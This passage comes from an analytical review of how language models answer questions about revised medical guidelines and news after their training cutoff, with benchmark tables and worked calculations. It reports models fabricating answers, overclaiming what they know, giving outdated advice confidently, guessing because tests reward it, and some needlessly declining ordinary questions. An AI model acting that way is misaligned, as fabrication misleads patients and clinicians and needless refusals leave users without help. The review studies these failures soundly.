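Vladika and colleagues suspect that older findings are more common in the training data. Outsiders cannot check this for most models, but the developers of OLMo 2 publish their training data. The researchers searched Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens, for the name of Cochrane's journal and found it 144,493 times. They then searched for the title of every review in MedRevQA. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews, as one would expect if older reviews have had more time to spread across the web.

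OLMo 2's main training data was a different collection. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95% of it came from the web, mostly from a set of pages called DCLM, and that it shared only some parts with Dolma, including the academic papers. The counts therefore don't describe the data OLMo 2 learned from, though the pattern may well be similar in both collections, since both draw on the public web.

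The titles are a bigger problem because all four versions of the urinary infection review have the same one, so a search for it returns the same number for the 2001 conclusion as for the 2019 one. The counts show that web pages mention long-established reviews more than recent ones, but not that they repeat an old conclusion more often than the one that replaced it. The results for OLMo 2 also weaken the explanation, which was meant to fit that model best, because OLMo 2 is one of the two models that matched the newer labels better.

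### How frequency could make an old finding win

The idea is still plausible, and it follows from how models learn. Suppose the training data contains 100 passages that answer a medical question, 80 with the old verdict and 20 with the new one, and nothing in the wording shows which is later. If p is the probability that the model gives to the old verdict, these passages contribute

−80 log p − 20 log(1 − p)

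to the sum that training reduces. This is smallest at p = 0.8, so the model ends up reproducing the proportions in its data. Vladika and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word at each step. Under that setting, a model with these probabilities gives the old verdict every time, and the 20 newer passages never show in its answers.

A model could repeat the old conclusion even if most of the relevant passages in its training data state the new one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that when one answer always takes the same form and competing answers take many, a model that reproduces training frequencies splits the competing answers' share among those forms. The paper is about correct and false answers, but the arithmetic would be the same for old and new ones. If 40 passages state the old finding in one standard phrase and 60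 state the new one in three equally common ways, each newer phrase gets 20% and the old one is the most likely output at 40%.

There is good evidence that models better remember what appears often in their training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall improved with model size and with how much the training data covered the topic. However, they measured how well models remember references, not how they choose between conflicting findings.

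Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that recent web crawls also contain many old pages, and that developers' attempts to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the models predicted the 2019 versions of its articles best. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, reported that LLaMA 2's answers were most accurate for 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022. They speculated that its data contained less about recent years, but did not check.

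How often a fact appears in training can't fully explain how well a model recalls it, because the order of training matters too. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on identical records about invented people whose jobs and other details changed over time. Models that saw the records in chronological order were best at the latest facts and poor at earlier ones, while models that saw them shuffled did reasonably well for every year, even though each fact appeared equally often in both cases. In Guan and colleagues' tests on medical guidelines, models asked what a guideline had recommended in an earlier year were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice, which a simple count would not predict either.

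A model may also give an outdated answer even when it can produce the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked four open models who held various posts, such as head of state or chief executive. Where a post had changed hands and a model could produce the newer name, it still defaulted to the older one in 4% to 10% of cases. Adding a date to the question, such as "As of 2024", produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models default to the older names because those names appeared more often in training, but they tested this only indirectly.

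Nobody in these studies counted how often the training data states each medical verdict and compared the counts with a model's answers. OLMo 2's data is public, so researchers could do this for the 512 changed questions. They would have to search for the findings, in all their different wordings, instead of the titles. If frequency causes the stale answers, they should be concentrated among questions where the data states the old verdict more often than the new one.

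## Hundreds of guideline revisions tested year by year

The society that writes a guideline decides what doctors should do about the evidence, sometimes years after Cochrane reviewers have weighed it. Guan and colleagues built their 721-question test, TempoMed-Bench, from such guidelines. Each question names the society and the year, and depends on one recommendation that changed between editions. The newer editions date from 2008 to 2026, so the researchers could plot a model's accuracy against the age of the guideline.

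### From 3,411 guideline histories to 721 questions

The guidelines came from PubMed Central, a free archive of over 7.5 million biomedical papers. The researchers kept every paper with "guideline" in its title or article type, 23,195 in all, though many only discussed guidelines. A language model identified those issued by a professional society and searched their text for mentions of earlier editions by the same society on the same topic. This step and a search of PubMed's lists of similar articles found at least one earlier edition for 3,411 guidelines.

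Most of these histories never became questions. The researchers needed the full text of every edition, and the archive often lacked one. A language model compared the available editions and listed the differences, and a second, stricter check scored them. A difference scored well only if both recommendations concerned the same disease, patients, stage and decision, and the newer one replaced or modified the older. New advice on something the older edition had not covered did not count. This rule would have excluded the pregnant woman in the hepatitis study, because the 2015 edition had no recommendation for her setting.

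For each of the 721 surviving pairs, a language model wrote a question in the style of an American medical exam. One is about a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) of 24.2, a waist of 87 centimetres, high blood pressure, raised blood sugar and a fatty liver. The task is to give the right diagnostic approach according to the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity.

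| Option (paraphrased) | Source |
|---|---|
| Use her waist measurement as well as her BMI, and diagnose clinical obesity because of her diabetes and fatty liver | 2024 guideline |
| Do not diagnose obesity, because her BMI is below 25 | 2022 guideline |
| Diagnose obesity from her waist alone | Neither |
| Scan her to measure body fat, but wait for a BMI of 25 before diagnosing | Neither |
| I do not know the answer | – |

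The answer key is debatable. The 2024 text requires a waist or body-fat measurement "in addition to BMI", and the patient's BMI is below the Korean threshold. The text does define clinical obesity "regardless of BMI", but under the guideline, doctors look for it in people whose obesity they have already confirmed. A model could therefore recall the 2024 guideline accurately and still choose the 2022 option.

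Another sample question has the opposite fault, because someone who had never heard of the guideline could get it right. The question describes a radiotherapy department that wants to replace its paper safety checklists, fill in treatment data automatically and set off alerts when values are out of tolerance. Only the correct option mentions those alerts, and it is also the longest. One wrong option is to skip risk analysis altogether.

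### What the models chose

The researchers asked the models each question closed-book, in three versions with the answer options arranged or labelled differently. The table shows seven of the 14 models. MedGemma is Google's family of medical models.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong option | "I don't know" | Current advice when it chose any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
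| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 83% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 68% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 58% |

The remaining answers were invalid. They made up about 9% of answers from each of the three GPT models and almost none from the others, so the problem looks more like formatting than medical knowledge. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, excludes both invalid answers and "I don't know". Guan and colleagues probably excluded them too when they reported GPT-5's closed-book accuracy as 79.7% elsewhere in the paper.

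Counting abstentions as errors changes the ranking. GPT-4o comes last in the second column, yet when it answered, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5, possibly because it abstained on the hardest questions. Similarly, MedGemma-4B scores higher than the much larger MedGemma-27B only because it almost never abstained. Anyone who wanted a model to avoid outdated advice would have preferred GPT-4o, which gave such advice half as often as GPT-5 but left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

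When the larger models were wrong, they mostly chose the outdated advice. GPT-5 picked it five times as often as the other two incorrect options combined, whereas random errors would have fallen on those two options twice as often as on the outdated advice. Llama-3.1-8B also picked the outdated advice more often than the other two combined, but less than twice as often. This is better evidence of stale knowledge than the Cochrane questions provided, though it looks slightly stronger than it is, because the outdated option was once real advice from a panel of experts, while a language model made up the other two, and some of those are easy to rule out.

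A score of 70.7% may also overstate how well a model would do with ordinary users. Every question gives the newer guideline's year, which few patients would mention, so the model doesn't have to work out that a newer guideline exists.

### A gradual decline

All the models did worse on newer guidelines. When Guan and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy by the year of the newer guideline, it fell in a roughly straight line, with no sharp drop at the model's training cutoff. They suggest that older guidelines are better represented in the training data, the same explanation Vladika and colleagues offered for the Cochrane results.

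The trend is believable, but its shape is less certain. The researchers checked it with a Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of years and counts how often the later year has lower accuracy. The test can detect a decline but doesn't show whether it was gradual. If accuracy had stayed level from 2008 to 2022 and then been lower but level from 2023 to 2026, all 15 × 4 = 60 comparisons between an early year and a late one would count as declines, and the test could well report a significant trend.

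The yearly averages are also imprecise. If the 721 questions were spread evenly over 19 years, there would be about 38 for each. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error for one year would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 38) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points either way. A ten-point drop at the cutoff could easily go unnoticed, particularly for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and had very few later years to be tested on. The data do rule out the simplest idea of a cutoff, in which a model knows everything before the date equally well and nothing after it.

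### How the COVID-19 result could also be true

In the COVID-19 study, accuracy "rose sharply only when" a model's presumed training data reached the newer guideline. This need not contradict the gradual decline that Guan and colleagues found, because the COVID-19 study tested several models on one guideline, while theirs followed each model across hundreds of revisions.

An average over many revisions can decline smoothly even if the model learns each one all at once. Suppose a model learns a revision as soon as enough text supports the new advice. For some revisions this happens years before the guideline comes out, because the trials are already famous. For others it happens years later, when textbooks and other papers have caught up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere from five years before publication to five years after. A model with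 cutoff year c will then have learned this share of the revisions published in year y:

(c − y + 5) / 10.

The share falls in a straight line from 100% for guidelines published five years before the cutoff to 50% for those published in the cutoff year and 0% for those published five years after it, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. If the ten-year window shrinks to a few months, the steady decline becomes an abrupt drop.

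COVID-19 probably had a very short window, because new trials kept changing the treatments and a large volume of text followed each change. *Development of Evidence-Based COVID-19 Management Guidelines for Local Context* based its recommendations on studies up to December 2021. When it compared them with version 7.1 of the World Health Organization's guideline, the treatments had already changed significantly. A model trained before such a change could hardly have learned the new advice from older papers.

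By comparison, one change in Guan and colleagues' data concerns patients with rectal cancer who have no detectable tumour left after drug treatment and radiation. In 2021 a group of Spanish cancer societies would not formally recommend monitoring these patients instead of operating, and reserved that approach for trials and selected patients. In 2025 the same group wrote that doctors should present monitoring as an option. The idea was in print throughout this period, so a model whose training data ended in 2023 might well choose the 2025 answer.

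The COVID-19 result might look less sharp if the researchers had tested more models. The five they name form an older group and a newer one, so any difference between them looks like a jump. Testing models with cutoffs spread over 2022 and 2023 would have shown whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually.

Researchers could also test the explanation on TempoMed-Bench by finding out when each piece of new advice first became common in the medical literature, then plotting accuracy by that date instead of the guideline's date. If the explanation is right, the slope should become much steeper near the cutoff.

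### The same statement for every year since 2000

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models' answers reflect when advice changed. They took guidelines with exactly two editions and turned the old and the new recommendation into separate statements. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with each statement according to the most recent guideline "on or before" that year, which gives 54 answers per case (27 years × 2 statements). The model should agree with the old statement until the year of the revision and with the new one from then on.

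GPT-5 got this right in 3.6% of cases. The paper's percentages all fit a total of 55 cases, which would make it two.

| Pattern of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always agrees with the new advice only | 7 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Always agrees with the old advice only | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
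| Agrees with both in every year | 0 | 3 | 8 | 29 |
| Rejects both in every year | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| No consistent pattern | 43 | 35 | 27 | 19 |

GPT-5 looks the least consistent, but consistency doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge. MedGemma-4B has a low count in the last row because it agreed with everything in more than half the cases.

Under this scoring, one stray answer among the 54 seems to be enough to make a case inconsistent. A model with an independent 94% chance of getting each answer right would get all 54 right in only about 3.5% of cases (0.94⁵⁴). GPT-5 was also more likely to give a stray answer because it was the only model that the researchers did not run with deterministic settings.

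Another problem is that the expected pattern includes agreement with the old advice in every year before the revision, even years before the old guideline existed. The earliest superseded guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001, so the benchmark has no guideline from 2000 or earlier to support its questions about 2000. One of these questions is whether a Chinese expert group's guideline on or before 2000 recommended routine lung scans for people who had burned coal at home for at least ten years. The best answer may be "No" or "I don't know", but for an old recommendation either answer would break the expected pattern.

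For these reasons, 3.6% is a poor measure of how much GPT-5 knows. A simpler test gives stronger evidence for the same conclusion. When the researchers changed the year in the multiple-choice questions to that of the older guideline, GPT-5 chose the older advice 37.7% of the time. If it had ignored the year, the figure would have been about 17%, the rate at which it chose the older advice in the original questions, excluding invalid answers and abstentions. The year therefore had some effect, but GPT-5 still got most of these questions wrong. This is partly because of the questions, which a language model wrote around the newer advice. For example, the radiotherapy department still wants the same automatic alerts when the question asks about the older edition.

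### Why old records need dated knowledge

A model that always agrees with the new advice would work well for a patient who needs treatment today, even if it didn't know what doctors recommended in 2019. That model needs to know only the new advice, while answering correctly for a given year also requires knowing the old advice and the year it changed.

The difference matters when someone uses a model to read old records. In 2019, a doctor following the guideline of the time might have left a man with hepatitis B untreated because his viral DNA was only 3,000 units per millilitre. A model that applied the 2024 threshold would label that decision a mistake. Researchers can be misled too. If a model applied the 2024 Korean definition of obesity to some records and the 2022 definition to others, obesity rates would appear to rise or fall even if nobody's weight had changed.

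Models do better with more general dated facts. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested models by telling them to answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. When asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was US president, three models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. This test was much easier, with two options and one date per question, and the researchers had discarded facts that none of their checking models knew.

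The success rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. With a knowledge cutoff in 2018, for instance, a model should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff. Models trained to reason before answering did better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% to 72%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48% to 53%. Reading medical records often requires this indirect kind of knowledge. To judge whether surgery was reasonable for a lung cancer patient in 2023, a model has to apply that year's staging rules, even if the question doesn't mention staging.

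### Advice that is older than its guideline

The hepatitis study showed that a model can agree with a guideline it has never seen. Tan and colleagues base their explanations for this on CPGBench, their benchmark of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation between a patient and a clinician. The researchers cut the conversation just before the clinician gave the advice and let the tested model reply. Another model judged whether the reply contained the recommendation. GPT-5's replies contained it in 63.2% of cases and GPT-4o's in 41.8%.

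GPT-4o succeeded on some guidelines published after its release on 13 May 2024, such as the yearly flu vaccine advice, which was carried over from earlier editions. Tan and colleagues did not count how often each of their explanations applied, so it is not known how much of the model's apparent knowledge came from earlier editions.

In another part of the benchmark, the models saw the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. GPT-5 identified the recommendation 79.5% of the time, which is not very informative because the conversation contained the advice. It gave the right title only 29.7% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 7.9% of the time. Models apparently learn much of their medical advice without firmly associating it with the source document. That may also be why they are so poor at dating the advice, since the date belongs to the document.

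Carried-over advice can make a model look far more current than it is. Suppose a new edition changes a tenth of its recommendations, and a model gets 80% of the unchanged ones and 30% of the changed ones right. (The figures are invented.) Its score on the whole edition is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%,

which hides its failure on most of what is new. A test of new knowledge has to separate the two groups. TempoMed-Bench contains only changed recommendations, so like the hepatitis study it can't detect over-updating.

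### Finding the real changes

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The publisher had revised 283 of the US topics between the two versions, but only 140 of them contained a substantive clinical change. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a Gemini model to turn these changes into 630 patient scenarios.

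One scenario describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an estimated 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The older advice was to start medication at 10%, and the revision lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get a drug as well as lifestyle advice. The revision also replaced the risk calculator, but the old one puts his risk at 8.1%, which is also between the two thresholds. Whichever calculator a model uses, its answer shows which threshold it applied.

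Without search, seven Gemini models, up to the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed the updated advice in an average of 70.9% of the scenarios and often gave the superseded advice instead. This score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 70.7% because the Gemini models had to write a treatment plan instead of choosing from a list. Some of the advice was also older than the dates suggest. The lower blood pressure threshold comes from a 2025 American guideline, but the reference work adopted it only after its December 2025 version, so a model trained on text from late 2025 could have learned it from the guideline itself.

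Researchers can rule out memorised guideline text by testing models before the guideline is public. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes how two models received the 2021 edition of a German-language lymphoma guideline in August 2025 and had to propose an update. Drafts of the real revision were confidential until the revision was published that October. But both models could search the web, so they could read any published trials the panel was relying on. Asking the same questions before publication but without web search would show how much of a coming guideline a model has already learned from the literature.

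## News events after the cutoff: when models decline and when they invent

Medical advice can appear in print years before a guideline adopts it, so a correct answer about a new guideline doesn't prove that the model was trained on that guideline. News events largely avoid this problem. The actor Adan Canto died on 8 January 2024, so no text from 2023 contains the date of his death. A model trained only on older text can decline to give a date or invent one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests 35 models on 1,713 such questions to find out when their knowledge ends and how they answer questions about later events.

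### Finding where knowledge drops

The researchers collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from widely reported stories. They checked every draft by hand and removed questions that someone could have answered in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. This left about seven questions per week. Guan and colleagues had several times fewer guideline questions per year, so a sudden drop is easier to detect with the news questions.

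The prompt told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Another language model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0, 1 or 2. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The researchers put each model's scores in order of event date and used an algorithm to find the dates where the average shifts. In its usual form, such an algorithm divides the sequence into stretches so as to minimise

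Σ (sᵢ − m)² + β × (number of breaks),

where sᵢ is the score on question i, m is the average score of the stretch containing that question, and β is a penalty that discourages breaks that only fit noise. Suppose eight questions score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and β is 2. With no break, the average is 1 and the total is 6. A break after the fourth question gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and a total of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so the algorithm adds it. A second break would cost another 2 and could save at most 1.5.

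The point where the average drops is an estimate of the model's effective cutoff. Cheng and colleagues needed each model's internal probabilities to trace the RedPajama models' knowledge to old copies of Wikipedia. Looking for a drop in the average requires only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Detected drops | Abstention after the last drop |
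|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

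Grok-4's knowledge drops off at about the cutoff date xAI states, but the model gave a date a year too early. Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore a poor way to find out. A model's training data probably contains more text about the cutoffs of older models than about the model's own.

GPT-OSS-120B's measured knowledge of news events drops ten months before its declared cutoff. A doctor who relied on the declared date would expect the model to know the March 2024 hepatitis B guideline, but that guideline came out after the drop.

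Claude Sonnet 4's average score has an early drop in February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues tentatively explain by a first round of training that ended around then, followed by more limited updates. The model declined 28.7% of questions before the drop and 46.8% from then until December 2024. If a declined question scores 0, the average score on the questions it did answer was 1.25 / 0.713 ≈ 1.75 in the first period and 0.93 / 0.532 ≈ 1.75 in the second, so its answers were just as good after the drop. The training explanation is uncertain because the model may have known less and declined accordingly, or it may only have become more cautious.

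At least 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a round of training in the same month. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or the web pages that all these companies use cover later events less well.

### Wrong answers, lucky answers and old answers

After their last drops, GPT-OSS-120B still answered 68% of the questions and Gemma 3 4B answered 87%. The abstention rates alone don't show how many of those answers were wrong, but the average scores set a minimum. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.19 after its drop. Any answer that earned credit got at least one point, so at most 19% of the questions can have earned any. The model must therefore have given answers worth nothing on at least

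67.8% − 19% = 48.8%

of the questions. The same calculation for Gemma 3 4B, which averaged 0.14, gives at least 73%. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives no useful minimum, because the model answered so rarely.

Most of these worthless answers were probably fabrications, since a new event usually has no earlier answer for a model to repeat. But a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still alive, which was true until 21 March 2025. In the terms used for guidelines, that is a stale answer. Correct answers can also mislead, because a model asked which of two tennis players won a semi-final has an even chance of guessing correctly.

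Pęzik and colleagues give a full breakdown of scores for one model, a version of Mistral Small trained further on additional text. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got full marks on 20, one point on 27 and no points on 205. The original Mistral Small tried to answer only 15 questions about events from 2025, got them all wrong, and declined nearly all the others. The further training seems to have removed most of the original's tendency to decline.

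These rates don't apply to medical guidelines, where an older answer usually exists. GPT-4o declined 99% of the news questions after its drop but only 37% of the questions about revised guidelines. However, many of those guidelines were old enough for it to have learned them.

### How much depends on the prompt

An instruction to write "I don't know" encourages models to abstain, and few patients would include one. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about events from 2015 to April 2025 without that instruction, telling them only to reply in the form "Answer: your answer". Most of the models still declined far more often for 2023–2025 than for earlier years, so the prompt alone doesn't explain abstention after the cutoff.

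They also found that some models declined needlessly. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, declined unusually often, even when asked about events before its cutoff. Qwen2-72B declined more often when the question was not in English, which would matter to a patient asking in Turkish or Amharic about a vaccine.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models with questions from the same collection about events from November 2024 to April 2026, all after the models' cutoffs. The models had no documents to consult and were allowed to abstain, and they got between 1.3% and 10.0% of the questions right. Some of those correct answers required no recent knowledge. One question, from an April 2026 news event, was about the office a Virginia politician had held from 2018 to 2022.

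The study doesn't report how many of the remaining answers were errors and how many were abstentions, but another of its conditions gives some indication of the split. In that condition, the models received a short passage that did not contain the answer, and they could use their own knowledge or abstain.

| Model | Abstained, events after the cutoff | Correct without any passage, same events |
|---|---|---|
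| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | 47% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.1 answered 40% of these questions. Most of those answers were probably wrong, since it had answered fewer than 5% correctly without a passage. Some may have come from misleading hints in the passage. GPT-5.1 abstained on only 5% of questions about events before the cutoff, so it did respond to whether an event came before or after it. It was the newest of the six models and was a year old when the study appeared.

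Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on text the user never sees. Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's question. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that certain unusual dates made small Llama models decline ordinary questions, in one case with the explanation that the model's knowledge had "stopped in 1963". The effect nearly vanished with plausible dates.

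### A blood test with no date in the question

Pęzik and colleagues also describe a medical case unlike their news questions. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) need intervention. The model based its answer on older standards from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which use higher thresholds. It didn't mention that the European Union set a limit of 15 µg/dL in February 2024, and it gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

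The model's declared cutoff is December 2023 and its last measured drop is in September 2023, so the EU limit was too recent for it by either date. This resembles the case of the hepatitis patient whose viral DNA level fell between the old and new thresholds. A worker whose blood lead had reached the European limit would seem well within the safe range, and might go on working with lead.

Whether the answer was outdated depends on where the workers are. Pęzik and colleagues call the US standards outdated, but the change they cite is European. The US standards might still have been right for a factory in Ohio, but they would have been wrong for one in Poland even before 2024. A good answer would have included a question about which country the workers were in, or given the limits for both places with their dates.

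Llama 3.1 70B would have been much more likely to decline if the question had been "What limit for lead in workers' blood did the EU set in February 2024?", judging by its 86% abstention rate on news after its last drop. That wording mentions a date and an event the model has never encountered, and developers train models to decline such questions. The model also has no ready answer to it. The question about the workers mentions no date or event, and the training data contains plenty of text about lead thresholds, so the old answer gets a high probability and nothing in the question makes "I don't know" a likely reply.

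Some evidence suggests that models respond more to the wording of a time limit than to the limit itself. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) asked models to reason as if from an earlier date. The models revealed fewer later facts when told to use "only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told to assume that it was that day, although the limit is essentially the same. *MINED* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text were slightly more likely to reject a question with an unanswerable future date than one with an unanswerable past date.

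*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how models handle hidden changes. It includes questions whose answers had changed since the newest tested model's cutoff, so the models should have expressed doubt. On these questions, the more accurate models tended to abstain less, perhaps because better-informed models have more old answers available. General improvement therefore won't necessarily solve the problem.

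### Claims of knowledge compared with knowledge

A model could still warn users about recent changes if it could identify the limits of its knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

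For each fact, a model first chose among three or four values. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission that it was a guess. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 "controlled" facts, which exclude figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Choosing at random would get about 27% of them right.

When GPT-5 misjudged its own knowledge, it was mostly too cautious. It got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts, though the different denominators mean these percentages aren't strictly comparable. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a value, and still right 61% of the time when it said it didn't. It almost never claimed to know facts from after the third quarter of 2024, where its measured knowledge ends.

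Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know about events up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% of the controlled ones right.

A prompt can also change what a model claims to know with little effect on its accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to predict the values as if it were an earlier date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

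GPT-5's low rate of claimed knowledge may be partly specific to finance. It picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices, perhaps because a closing price of $55.51 is easier to recognise in a list than to recall. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes and get heavy press coverage, the rate of claimed knowledge was much closer to accuracy in all four of the larger models. Major guideline changes might be more like those decisions than like share prices, but the study didn't test any.

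Effective cutoffs also seem to depend on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ends in mid-2021 on these financial facts, but its last drop on news is in September 2023. The two studies define the boundary differently, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, to find out how current a model's medical knowledge is, a hospital would have to test it with dated medical questions.

### Why guessing pays

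Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both main stages of training contribute to confident errors. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, including facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that if a model's probabilities fit its training data well, the share of such facts it gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear only once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. A drug dose published after the cutoff isn't in the training data at all, and a model often can't work it out from anything else.

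Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but developers want high scores on standard tests, and most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit at best. Almeida and colleagues also counted a refusal as a wrong answer on the news questions they used.

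They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

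This penalty would discourage fabrication more than stale advice, because a model can assign a high probability to an old answer. If it gave the old lead threshold a probability of 95%, its expected score for answering would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, so it would answer. The penalty can reduce stale advice only if training includes enough questions with changed answers for the model to become less confident about facts that tend to change.

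Results from Kirichenko and colleagues support the argument about rewards. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than versions without this training. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. In another family of models, Tülu 3, the early stages of fine-tuning mostly increased abstention, while a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced it. Most of the questions lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, so the results don't show how reasoning training affects outdated medical advice.

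### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty for wrong answers into training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model was trained on 25,600 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. It gained 1 point for a correct answer, scored zero for abstaining and lost points for a wrong answer. Stating the penalty in the prompt was not enough to make the model weigh its answers accordingly, and the researchers attribute to training the trade-off it learned between answering and abstaining. Test instructions like those Kalai and colleagues propose may therefore have little effect unless developers also train for them.

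*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline an unanswerable question and then identify the missing information or ask for it. This would help with the blood-lead question, where the model could ask which country the workers are in. It would help less with the date, because the model would first have to recognise that the limit might have changed.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that models trained to abstain in one domain often fail to do so in others, and that later fine-tuning can undo the effect. A company that fine-tunes a cautious model on clinic conversations should test afterwards whether it still abstains.

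In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested when models abstain from answering medical exam questions. They gave some questions an option to abstain, removed important patient details from others, and did both to a third group. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Using larger models or prompting for step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

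Human annotators then judged a sample of the questions that lacked details and included an option to abstain. They considered abstention appropriate in 77.55% of cases, but the model abstained in only 13.16% of those. Of all the model's abstentions, 71.43% were appropriate. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 49 cases.

| | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention appropriate | 5 | 33 |
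| Abstention unnecessary | 2 | 9 |

If that is the sample, the figures are very imprecise, but failing to abstain on 33 of the 38 questions that called for it is still a poor result. The missing information was about the patient, which should be easier to notice than a guideline revision that the question doesn't mention. The model also declined two of the 11 questions it could reasonably have answered. Training it to decline more readily would probably correct some of the 33 failures, but might also leave more of the 11 answerable questions unanswered.

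## The 2026 US childhood vaccine schedules: when authorities disagree

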